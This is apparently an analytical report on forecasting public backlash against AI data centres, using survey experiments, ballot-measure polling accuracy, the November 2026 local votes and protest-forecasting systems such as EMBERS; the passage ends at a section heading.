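The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomised experiment comparing data centres with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills (*Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026). Cole (2026) reports in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* that people opposed data centres more than nuclear plants. They also expected fewer local jobs and benefits from a data centre than from a warehouse. Cole attributes the opposition to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government rather than to worries about living nearby.

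That explanation is weaker evidence than the comparison itself. Researchers can randomly assign people to read about a landfill but not to distrust technology companies, and people who distrust them may differ from everyone else in other ways. The New Jersey polls fit the explanation only partly, because opposition was higher when the site was closer to respondents' homes. Still, most of the people who opposed a data centre in their town also opposed one anywhere in the state, as they would if their real objection were to the industry.

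If so, promises about AI itself might reduce opposition to a building. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). It found that 57% opposed a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the data centre came with safety guardrails. The 19-point difference probably exaggerates what a promise would achieve, because some of it may come from alarming people with the phrase "no AI-specific rules". A third wording that didn't mention AI rules would separate the two effects. A town council also has little power over how a company trains its models, so residents might not believe the promise.

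### Arguments about AI and willingness to act

Researchers can vary what people hear about AI as well as the proposal they are asked to judge. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and jobs, or to read nothing. They then asked whether politicians should intervene and offered a choice of three real petitions on Change.org.

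Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of the petitions. The table shows how much each statement changed those percentages.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear effect |

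The pessimistic statement changed people's opinions but did not make them more willing to act. The statements had the most influence on the policy views of people who had disagreed with them beforehand, which brought the two sides closer together. Battiston and colleagues argue that this helps explain why AI had not become a polarising issue, because a party would gain little by taking an extreme position. When they resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents a couple of months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences.

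An earlier paper by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, *No Rage Against the Machines*, supports the same conclusion. In three experiments, Zhang gave American workers information about how automation affects employment. The information convinced them that machines threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

Two years later, candidates in several American states were campaigning against data centres, and some of them won. The experiments tested a general argument about jobs, read once, and their results may still hold for that. But unlike a rezoning hearing, the argument gave people no one to blame and nothing to vote on. The subtitle of the Battiston paper, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, also overstates the result. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, and a campaign against an AI project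 would be unlikely to use either. The optimistic statement might interest a company more, since it made people slightly less likely to sign anything. But the drop was only three points, and the company's opponents would be talking to the same people.

### Whether people do what they say

Almost 43% of the whole sample in that study said they intended to sign one of the petitions. At the end of the survey, respondents could click through to Change.org to sign, and about 3% of the sample did. That is roughly one in 14 of those who said they would.

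Forecasters should remember that ratio when they see a poll about petitions. In Verasight's survey, 40% said they would sign a petition against a local data centre. In Trenton, Ohio, that share of registered voters would be nearly 3,300 people, or about 230 if only one in 14 followed through. The residents' actual petition had 336 signatures, much closer to the discounted figure than to the raw one. The match is partly luck, because a neighbour with a clipboard is harder to refuse than a web link, and the organisers may have stopped once they thought they had enough.

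Conjoint experiments usually ask people which proposal they prefer, not what they will do. The best test of whether those preferences carry over to real votes comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities held secret ballots until 2003 on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, including their age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto recreated those decisions in 2014 for *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015). They recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, showed them invented applicants described in similar detail, and analysed the answers of people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the real referendums.

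Origin had the largest effect in the real votes. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers tried five survey formats and compared the effects of 21 applicant characteristics with those in the real votes. They then repeated one format with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

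| Survey format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with the pattern in real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Two applicants in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Two applicants described in text, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
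| One applicant described in text, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Two in a table, must choose one (students and staff) | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

The average errors make the surveys look more accurate than they were. Most characteristics had little effect in the real votes, so a survey could miss the one that mattered and still have a low average error. For example, the format with a single applicant described in text detected no clear penalty for origin, yet its average error was only four points. The correlations are a better guide, and they support showing two applicants side by side and letting people reject both.

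Lundgren and Tallberg's main results come from the "must choose one" format, which did noticeably worse. It greatly exaggerated voters' preference for applicants born in Switzerland, but it reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants well, so its broad rankings deserve some trust. The result for students and staff was poor, so companies that test proposals on whoever is easy to recruit may get misleading results.

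Even the best format underestimated opposition. It implied that voters would reject about 21% of applicants, when they had rejected 37%. More than half of the respondents in that format accepted every applicant they saw. A developer who relied on such a survey could learn which version of a project people disliked least and still badly underestimate how many would vote against it.

A German study is less encouraging about how well survey experiments predict behavior. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent employers 3,002 invented applications for apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. Employers had been seven percentage points less likely to invite applicants with Turkish names when responding to the applications, but the names made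 no difference in the survey.

The survey also failed on a question less embarrassing than discrimination, which employers might have been ashamed to admit. Applicants who had dropped out of college did no worse than others in reality, but five points worse in the survey. Leaving out respondents who rushed or tended to give flattering answers about themselves did not help. The overall invitation rates were close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey, though the mix of applicants was not quite the same. The German survey therefore came near the overall level but missed the pattern of differences between applicants, roughly the opposite of the Swiss surveys.

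The effort a decision takes may explain some of this. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys could work better for decisions that take little effort, whereas an employer who invites someone to an interview has to spend time on it. Swiss voters only had to mark a ballot, using the same information that the survey later provided. If effort does matter, a conjoint experiment should predict how people would vote on a data centre better than whether they would spend their evenings organising against it. Neither study was about technology, so this is an educated guess.

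### What every survey leaves out

Respondents in a conjoint experiment read an accurate list of features and hear no arguments from opponents. In a real dispute, opponents decide which feature people talk about, and they can describe it unfairly or present the plan as a reckless change to the status quo. A conjoint experiment that described Germany's heating law correctly would have missed the mistaken fear that people would have to replace working boilers. A more realistic version would first show a random half of the sample the most damaging leaflet that opponents are likely to print, including any misleading claims.

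Organisers are harder to add to a survey. It treats each respondent as a separate individual, but a petition depends on a few people who knock on everyone else's doors. The 14,239 interviews in seven countries could not have shown whether a town in Ohio has an organiser like Angela Huffman. A forecaster would need to find out in the town itself whether such people exist and whether they have started work.

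Survey respondents pay nothing for choosing a strict rule, and opponents don't have to give up evenings or risk arguments with neighbours who want the jobs. A researcher can reduce this problem by stating each proposal's monthly cost in dollars, and by ending the survey with a chance to take real action, as Battiston and colleagues did.

A developer choosing between versions of a project could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. The experiment should recruit people who can vote in the town, show them two versions side by side, and let them reject both. If 400 residents each compared five pairs and also said which version they preferred in each, the margin of error on the gap between two versions of a feature would be about three points, or somewhat more because one person's answers resemble each other. That is enough to detect the 12-point effect for safety, but not the three-point preferences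 for government and international rules. The developer can then drop the features that reduce support the most, though a better design justifies lowering the forecast only modestly below the base rate.

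## Turning poll results into expected votes

Issue polls, which ask whether people support a policy, can differ from the vote by even more than the Swiss citizenship surveys did. In 2016 Nevadans voted on whether to require background checks for private gun sales. Survey data suggested that 86% of them supported such checks, but the measure passed with only 50.4% of the vote. If a poll finds that 76% of people oppose a local data centre, a forecaster needs to know whether to expect 76% of voters to vote against it or 45%.

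### How issue polls compare with votes

The Nevada figures come from a study by Jonathan Robinson, of the data firm Catalist, and the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides. They matched about 200 state ballot initiatives since 1958 with estimates of public opinion on the same subjects in the same states. Most states have few polls, so the researchers estimated each state's opinion with a statistical model that combines national surveys with census data. Robinson told Grossmann (2022), in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, that the correlation between estimated support and the actual vote was between 0.6 and 0.7.

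A correlation that high makes polls a useful guide to which measures will do better than others. But it doesn't show that polls accurately predict each measure's share of the vote, because they could overestimate every measure's share by 20 points and still correlate perfectly with the results.

*Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (Morris, 2021) reports that polls overestimated support for popular measures and underestimated it for unpopular ones, so votes tended to be closer than the polls implied. The errors didn't consistently favour liberals or conservatives. Gun control, laws requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion, and minimum wage rises all did worse at the ballot than in surveys, though the minimum wage rises still passed. The gaps were smallest on issues that divided the public fairly evenly.

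About 90% of the initiatives had majority support in surveys, presumably because campaigners pick ideas that poll well. The study therefore contains many examples of popular ideas losing support and few of unpopular ideas gaining it.

Some proposals with large majorities in polls also win large majorities in votes. The Fulcrum describes a Maine measure against foreign spending on elections that won 86% of the vote, after a 2022 national survey found 79% support for the idea.

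### Why large majorities shrink

Polls and ballots often put the same idea in very different words. The survey question behind the Nevada estimate was a plainly worded one about background checks for all gun sales. The ballot question was whether to amend chapter 202 of the state's statutes, with exceptions that a voter would have had to look up. Surveys also usually cover all adults, who are a little more liberal than those who vote, as Morris points out. This difference could explain some of the error on gun control, but it should have made polls underestimate support for parental consent, which they overestimated.

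Robinson, Warshaw and Sides suspected that status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the present arrangement once a choice is presented as a change, might explain why ballot measure results differ from polls. *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* describes their two sets of experiments. In 2020, about 3,000 people answered questions on paid family leave and government-run health care. Some said whether they would support a government-run health care system, and others whether they would support "changing from the current system" to one. In 2022, about 6,000 people answered questions on background checks, parental consent, marijuana and expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Each person saw a standard survey question, a version that stressed the change, or the wording of a real ballot measure.

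Stressing the change tended to lower support, mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favour, and ballot language sometimes lowered it just as much. But Robinson and colleagues conclude that status quo bias probably explains only some of the gap, and the effect wasn't always in the direction they predicted. In a separate experiment, *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* (2017), the wording moved the vote by five to eight points on five policies affecting minority groups, with the largest effect on the least informed people. In Nevada, an effect that large would still leave about 30 of the 36 points unexplained.

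Campaigns may account for much of the rest. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2018) reports two survey experiments in which arguments against a measure increased "no" votes, but arguments for it did not increase "yes" votes. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz think this is because criticism sways people more than praise does, not because uninformed voters start out inclined to vote no.

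The right explanation determines how much a forecaster can rely on an early poll. If the prospect of a legal change puts people off, a poll that reads out the ballot text will already reflect most of the lost support. But if criticism of the measure puts them off, the same poll will overstate support until opponents start campaigning.

Washington State's votes on a carbon tax suggest how much a campaign can reduce support for a measure. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, studied two ballot measures. The 2016 measure would have returned the money through lower taxes, and 40.75% of voters supported it. The 2018 measure would have spent the money on environmental projects, and 43.44% supported it. In a poll of 400 registered voters a month before the 2018 vote, 50% supported the measure, 36% opposed it and 14% were undecided. Even if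 every undecided voter had voted no, the measure would have tied. So either the poll was wrong or some supporters changed their minds or stayed at home.

During the 2018 election, the researchers also surveyed about 3,000 people nationwide. After adjusting for ideology and demographics, they found that support for the tax was about 20 points lower in Washington than in other states, although people in Washington were not unusually opposed to 11 other environmental policies. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to the state's real campaigns and votes.

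The 20-point figure is rough. The respondents were volunteers from an online marketplace, and the abstract of the 2023 published version no longer mentions the figure. Campaign spending probably contributed, since opponents outspent supporters by $31.6 million to $16.4 million in 2018. But in 2016 supporters spent more than twice as much as opponents, and their measure did slightly worse than the 2018 one.

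### Converting a poll into a probability

Some error would remain even if nobody changed their mind. *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?* (Funk 2013) compared 184 Swiss national votes with surveys from the following two or three weeks that asked people how they had voted. The average gap was 4.7 percentage points. In the worst case, 72% of respondents said they had supported a law to improve conditions for working mothers, but only 55% of voters had. Respondents also exaggerated their support for the winning side. So a survey taken after a town rejects a data centre will probably overstate how many people voted against it.

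Funk's surveys asked about votes that had already happened, so they can't show how well polls predict. Dan Hopkins, a political scientist, collected 438 survey questions about upcoming state ballot measures from 2003 to 2010. He reported in The American Prospect that the polls missed the result by an average of 7.8 points. They underestimated support for bans on same-sex marriage by 8.3 points. They also underestimated support for limits on immigration and for looser marijuana laws, probably because some people were embarrassed to tell an interviewer what they thought. Opposing a data centre carries little stigma, so embarrassment should distort polls about AI less.

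Hopkins doesn't specify whether the 7.8-point error is in one side's share of the vote or in the margin between the two sides, which changes twice as fast. A forecaster needs to know which before using the figure, and Hopkins gives enough information to work it out. He reports that in 26.5% of the polls, the vote differed from the poll by more than the swing needed to erase a lead of 56% to 36%.

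The 7.8-point average error is almost certainly in vote share rather than margin. Without the undecided, 56 to 36 is a share of 60.9%, so the swing needed to reverse the result is 10.9 points. If polling errors follow a bell curve (normal distribution), an average error of 7.8 points implies a standard deviation of 7.8 × √(π/2), or about 9.8 points. Errors larger than 10.9 points should then occur 26.6% of the time, almost exactly the figure Hopkins reports. If the 7.8 points referred to the margin, an error of more than 20 points would be needed, which would occur only about 4% of the time.

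A forecaster can now calculate the probability that a measure passes:

Probability = Φ((s − d − 50) / 9.8)

Here s is the measure's percentage support among people who took a side, d is any discount for status quo bias, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. For a measure polling at 60% with no discount, the number is 10/9.8, or 1.02, and the probability is 85%. With a five-point discount, the low end of the wording effect in the experiments, the number is 5/9.8, or 0.51, and the probability falls to 70%.

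Polls of candidates are much more accurate than polls of ballot measures. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues) examined 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of races for president, senator and governor. Their error was about 3.5 points, compared with 9.8 for ballot measures. A candidate polling at 60% is therefore almost certain to win, and someone used to following these races will tend to be overconfident about ballot measures. Averaging polls of the same race helps less than one might hope, because they often miss in the same direction.

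A poll's timing matters at least as much. Jarvis (2013), in *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions?*, compared polls with results for 89 California measures from 1998 to 2010. The first poll was taken four months before the vote on average, and its correlation with the result was only 0.38, even with undecided voters excluded. The last poll, usually taken within two weeks of the vote, had a correlation of 0.87. Support fell by nearly 11 points on average between the first poll and the vote, and only 38 of the 70 measures that led in the first poll passed. The pollster read respondents the official ballot text, so campaigns are a likelier cause of most of that fall than differences in wording.

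The table applies the formula with no discount, with a five-point discount, and with the 11-point fall that Jarvis found after a first poll.

| Support in the poll, without the undecided | No discount | Five-point discount | 11-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 58% | 38% | 18% |
| 55% | 70% | 50% | 27% |
| 60% | 85% | 70% | 46% |
| 65% | 94% | 85% | 66% |
| 70% | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| 76% | Over 99% | 98% | 94% |

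These probabilities are less precise than they look. Several of the 438 questions may have been about the same measure, and early polls probably have a wider spread of errors than 9.8 points. The discount also counts some of the error twice, because any status quo bias is already part of the 7.8 points. Correcting for this would reduce the standard deviation to about 8.4 and raise the 70% figure only to 72%.

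Washington's second carbon tax polled at 58% with undecided voters excluded. The formula would have put its chance of passing at 80%, or 63% with the discount, and it lost. One loss at 63% isn't surprising, but a forecaster who knew that a well-funded opposition was about to start advertising should have given it a lower chance.

### The data centre votes of 3 November 2026

Lundry tracked 47 local data centre measures in ten states, an unusually large test. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46, with a median share of 77%. Exit polls by NBC and CBS each found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, and the AP Voter Poll found that about three-quarters did. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed.

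Exit polls come too late for a forecaster, but earlier polls pointed the same way. In CNBC's October poll, 83% of the people who took a side did not want a data centre within ten miles of their home. The median result was six points lower. That drop is close to the five-point discount and far smaller than the one in Nevada.

The results were lopsided even where little seemed to be at stake. Wilmington voters overturned all four rezonings on their ballot, although the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart over the summer. They may have distrusted the reports about the deal, or wanted to keep the land from the next developer.

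Across all 47 measures, the restricting side won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. The median share across measures was higher, at 77%, so opposition was probably somewhat weaker in the larger places, though not in all of them. Alhambra, a Californian city of 80,000, voted 83% to lock in its ban, with some ballots still to count, and Morgan County in Illinois voted 88% for restriction.

The kind of measure made more difference:

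| What voters decided | Measures | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on allowing data centres | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| A procedural rule that did not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required a bond to be posted before any very large data centre could get a tax break. It passed with 87% of the vote.

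### Why the majorities held

Status quo bias normally hurts whoever proposes a change, and in these votes the data centre was the change. People who wanted their town to stay as it was could therefore vote against a rezoning or for a ban. Nevada's vote on background checks was different, because people who liked things as they were had a reason to vote no.

The averages offer a partial check on this explanation. Voters wary of any new law should have hesitated over bans, which change the law. Yet the blanket bans did almost as well as the votes on specific projects, most of which were only about stopping something. The 25 bans, size limits and moratoriums averaged 73%, six points below the votes on specific projects. That gap is about the size of the wording effect in the experiments, so a little of the usual bias may have remained. But the towns also differed in other ways, and a limit of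 25 megawatts is harder to judge than a plain ban.

Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz's explanation would fit the results too. Opponents had a project to criticise, while developers mostly had to praise it, and praise seems to win few votes. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need towns where somebody paid for a serious campaign against a ban, such as one warning about lost tax revenue. If support for the ban collapsed there, that would suggest criticism matters more than whether people saw the data centre, rather than the ban, as the change.

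The usual shrinkage did appear in the five procedural measures. A forecast based on the 76% in the exit polls would have overestimated support for them by 25 points on average, or by 19 points excluding the restricting side's only defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected tighter reviews.

Two of the other procedural measures passed narrowly. In Grove City, Ohio, 55% voted to require a public vote on large developments. In Sprigg Township, also in Ohio, 53% of 627 voters backed zoning, which was the township's only way to get a say over a data centre planned at an old power plant. But zoning also limits what residents can do with their own land, so some people who disliked the data centre probably voted against zoning. In both places, as in Nevada, adopting the rule meant changing the status quo.

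Naming the target seems to have mattered more generally. The restricting side averaged 76% in the 38 measures whose text mentioned data centres and 64% in the nine that did not. Pollsters should therefore read out the ballot text. If no poll has done so and the text doesn't mention data centres, a reasonable guess for the vote is about 20 points below the general level of opposition to them. This method would have given the five procedural measures an expected vote of 56% and a 73% chance of passing. Four of the five did pass, but this is not independent evidence for the method, since the 20 points come from the same five votes.

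### Differing counts and self-selected towns

Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports 41 measures, the same total as Ballotpedia. Trapnell and Lundry both report 21 measures in Ohio, so the six extra measures in Lundry's total are probably in other states.

Lundry's figures come from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that sorts every outcome into "restrict" or "allow", however the question was phrased. It includes voter-approval rules only if they were written to stop a data centre, so the compiler has to judge motives. Ballotpedia's list seems to have been broader in at least one respect, because it included a ban on some kinds of battery storage in Emporia, Kansas.

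None of this changes the overall result, but the 47 measures were not all independent tests. The same people voted on all four of Wilmington's rezonings on the same day, and all seven moratoriums were in Maine. If Wilmington's four rezonings count as one measure, the restricting side won 43 of 44.

A bigger problem is that these towns were probably more hostile to data centres than the country as a whole, because a measure usually reaches the ballot after residents have gathered signatures or officials have noticed that people are angry. The close match between the towns' median vote and the national exit polls may therefore be partly a coincidence. If 85% of residents in a typical one of these towns had opposed data centres before the campaign, the 77% result would be an eight-point fall, which a comparison with national polls would miss. Only polls of the same towns before the vote could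 show whether opposition fell.

In an earlier vote, in April 2026, the small Wisconsin city of Port Washington, which already had a data centre project, approved limits on future ones by about two to one, according to Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*. Support was about ten points below the November median. Opposition was rising in national polls over those months, which might explain the difference, but so might the town itself or the wording of its measure.

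A statewide vote would avoid much of this selection. Ohio may hold one in 2027 if organisers collect enough signatures for their proposed ban. In October a Bowling Green State University poll, which Trapnell cites, found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. If that support fell by the 11 points typical in California, the measure would get 60% of the vote and have about an 85% chance of passing once it qualified. A chance of perhaps 70% to 75% seems wiser, because the poll asked about a temporary ban and the industry has far more reason to spend money on a statewide vote than on a township vote.

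### Candidates in Ohio and Texas

Data centres were also an issue in elections for office, where their effect is much harder to measure. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat the Republican senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had reportedly described data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centres. University of Houston polling had found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bills.

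Several writers concluded that opposition to data centres had helped Democrats. Chow credits it with helping to shape key races. Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republicans' links with an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. In their August survey, 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Many Republican voters therefore disagreed with the party's more industry-friendly candidates on this issue, but the survey result does not show how many of them switched their vote.

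Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. One district chosen after the results were known is weak evidence. A fairer test would compare every district that had a data centre dispute with similar districts that had none.

Democrats also did well for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory, though not such a large one. Besides winning in Ohio and Texas, Democrats took governorships in Georgia, Iowa and Nevada and gained Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa. The swing was so broad that Brown and Hinojosa might have won whatever they said about data centres.

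Data centres would have had to move about 2.5% of Ohio's voters from Husted to Brown to turn a narrow defeat into Brown's five-point win. In the TrueDot survey, 33% of voters nationally said the issue had influenced their vote when the question made it easy to say no. If Ohio was similar, about one in 13 of them would have had to switch, which is possible. If only the 3% who ranked data centres first could have switched, five in six of them would have had to, which is very unlikely because many were presumably Democrats who would have voted for Brown anyway.

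Anger about data centres may also have been partly anger at politicians. In the same survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% cited data centres themselves. Lundry sees the data centre as the one part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against. If Lundry is right, a candidate like Brown gained by using data centres to talk about electricity bills, and a poll about data centres alone would be a poor guide to how many votes the subject could change.

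Precinct results could help show whether data centres reduced Husted's vote. If they did, his support should have fallen further near proposed sites than in similar precincts elsewhere in Ohio. That comparison would miss any effect of Brown's advertisements that was the same across the state.

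## Reading social media, petitions and local organising

Converting a poll into a vote share is useful only if there is a vote, and in many towns that depends on a few residents collecting petition signatures. A survey will probably miss most of them. If 20 of a town's 8,000 voters are running the campaign, a random sample of 400 will contain about one of them. It is cheaper to look at who is already posting about the project, circulating petitions, attending hearings and hiring lawyers.

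### Ranking signs by their cost

*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) points out that polls are a poor guide to people's priorities because answering requires no sacrifice, while protesters give something up for their cause. Forecasters can roughly rank other signs of backlash the same way, by how much each demands of the people taking part.

| Sign | Cost to the person | Main weakness |
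|---|---|---|
| Like or share | A second | The person may live anywhere |
| Post or comment | A few minutes | A handful of people can write most of them |
| Online petition | A minute | Officials can usually ignore it |
| Legal petition for a vote | A few minutes, with a name and address on record | Depends on how hard the organisers work |
| Attendance at a hearing | An evening, in front of neighbours | Leaves out people who work evenings |
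| Donation | Money | One rich donor can look like a movement |
| Lawsuit | Often thousands of dollars and many months | Needs only one plaintiff, and often comes late |

Signs of opposition that take money or effort, such as hiring a lawyer, should predict backlash better than angry posts do, because people who are only mildly annoyed rarely go that far. Suppose that 13% of projects become contested, the share in Heatmap Pro's count for 2025. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose also that angry posts target 90% of the projects that become contested and 60% of the others, and that opponents hire a lawyer early in 30% of the first group and 2% of the second. Seeing angry posts would raise the probability that a project becomes contested only from 13% to 18%, while seeing a lawyer would raise it to 69%. The drawback is that the absence of a lawyer would lower the probability only to about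 10%, because most projects that become contested have no lawyer at that stage either.

Some acts that take effort are part of the resistance as well as evidence of it. Wilmington's 1,529 signatures forced a referendum, whereas ministers could ignore half a million British signatures against age checks.

Opposition often moves up this list. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* describes disputes that went from Facebook comments to hearings so crowded that some cities moved them outdoors. In Festus, Missouri, four council members then lost their seats over a $6 billion data centre. In Edgecombe County, North Carolina, Vietnam veteran David Batts told the commissioners who had approved a data centre, "We will primary you", and then unseated a four-term incumbent. But reporters look for stories like these after an upset, and nobody has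 counted the similar threats that failed. Hundreds of people attended meetings in Howell Township before the developer withdrew, yet opponents in three similar counties lost. The ranking is plausible, but it still needs to be tested on projects where somebody recorded the signs before the outcome was known.

### How EMBERS forecast protests

The best test of forecasting from public signs comes from a different kind of resistance. From November 2012 a system called EMBERS forecast protests, strikes and other unrest in ten Latin American countries, with funding from IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, describe four stages:

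1. **Collection.** The system gathered tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and other public data.
2. **Enrichment.** Software identified the people and places in each message and turned phrases such as "tomorrow" into dates.
3. **Prediction.** Five models worked separately. One looked for calls to protest on a future date and ignored any tweet with fewer than 20 retweets. Another estimated the probability of unrest from economic data and daily counts of protest-related words. A third began with a few words such as "march" and added new ones from the tweets it found, which let it pick up Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper. The fourth tracked how a topic spread between Twitter users, and the last projected recent patterns forward.
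4. **Fusion.** The system merged duplicate alerts, filled in missing details from past events and dropped alerts that seemed likely to be poor.

Each alert gave a date, a place, the group expected to protest, its reason and a probability. The system emailed its alerts to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, before the outcomes were known, and MITRE's analysts later compared them with protests reported in newspapers.

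Precision is the share of alerts that matched a real event, and recall is the share of real events that an alert matched. Muthiah and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

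In an earlier evaluation by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the system had a lead time of 8.9 days, a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.82. The results also showed a trade-off between false alarms and missed protests. In Brazil the system caught every protest on MITRE's list, but fewer than half of its alerts were correct. In Paraguay every alert was correct, but the system missed about a third of the protests.

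The scoring was generous. Lead time was measured to the date of the newspaper report, so an alert could earn credit even if the protest had already begun. An alert with the right country but the wrong city also counted as correct if it came within seven days of the event. With hundreds of protests a month across the ten countries, some alerts would have matched a protest by chance.

Comparing EMBERS with a simple model that projected the previous three months forward is therefore more informative than the precision figure. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on a four-point scale of how well alerts matched events, and 1.0 higher when an alert had to be within 300 kilometres of the event to count as a match. Its advantage was largest during major uprisings, while in ordinary months the simple model did about as well.

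The stated probabilities were less impressive. EMBERS reported one minus the Brier score, so its 0.76 in the 2014 evaluation corresponds to a Brier score of 0.24. Giving every alert a 69% chance, the actual hit rate, would have earned a better score of 0.21. At month 36 the two scores were about equal, at 0.12 and 0.11. A forecaster would have needed to know the hit rate in advance to use this method, but the comparison suggests that EMBERS was better at finding protests than at assigning a probability to each alert.

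EMBERS did not predict the start of Brazil's huge protests of June 2013, which began over a 20-centavo rise in fares, but it tracked their growth well. About 68% of its alerts in that period came from its model for detecting announced protests. In March 2015 it missed a surge in Brazil because its new date-reading software handled Portuguese badly. It underestimated a day of protest in Mexico partly because people wrote the date as a hashtag, "#1Dmx".

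EMBERS did best when organisers had announced their plans. That is encouraging for anyone watching a local project, because councils publish agendas and petitions have deadlines. When the researchers used only social media, lead time fell by 55%. When they used only news and other traditional sources, it rose by 30%, but recall fell by a third. Local newspapers and council calendars may therefore give earlier warning than social media.

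### Why tweets failed to predict elections

Researchers who tried to predict elections from Twitter had much less success. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) found that researchers had written all the early "predictions" after the vote. They could choose the dates, keywords and parties that worked, and those whose method failed had less reason to publish.

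In the best-known example, Tumasjan and colleagues counted tweets that mentioned the parties already in parliament before Germany's 2009 election. The parties' shares of those tweets differed from their shares of the vote by an average of 1.65 percentage points, which was almost as accurate as the polls. Jungherr and colleagues repeated the count with different dates, and the error changed considerably. When they included every party on the ballot, the method predicted a win for the Pirate Party, a small party popular with internet users that had won 2% of the vote.

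Metaxas and colleagues tested two common methods on six American races in 2010: counting tweets, and using software to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. Each method identified three of the six winners, no better than expected by chance. In Kentucky the tweet count picked the right winner, but its average error was almost 40 points, so even the successes were partly luck.

Livne and colleagues studied 700 American candidates to measure how much tweets add to what a forecaster already knows. Their model picked 81.5% of winners without tweets and 83.8% with them.

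Several problems caused these failures. Twitter's users were not a representative sample of voters, and only two of the studies that Gayo-Avello reviewed restricted their data to people in the right place. Doing so is difficult because, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues note, only about 5% of tweets carried a location tag, and these came from people with smartphones, who tended to be richer. Most of the studies also made no attempt to remove spam, propaganda or automated accounts. Language models now make fake accounts cheaper to run and harder to spot. *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021) reports that the techniques for measuring sentiment had changed only slightly by the end of the decade.

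Researchers have since lost much of the data as well. EMBERS collected tweets and Facebook event pages through public interfaces. Facebook restricted access to events and groups in 2018, and Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023. A forecasting method built around one platform may be unusable a year later.

### Posts and comments about AI projects

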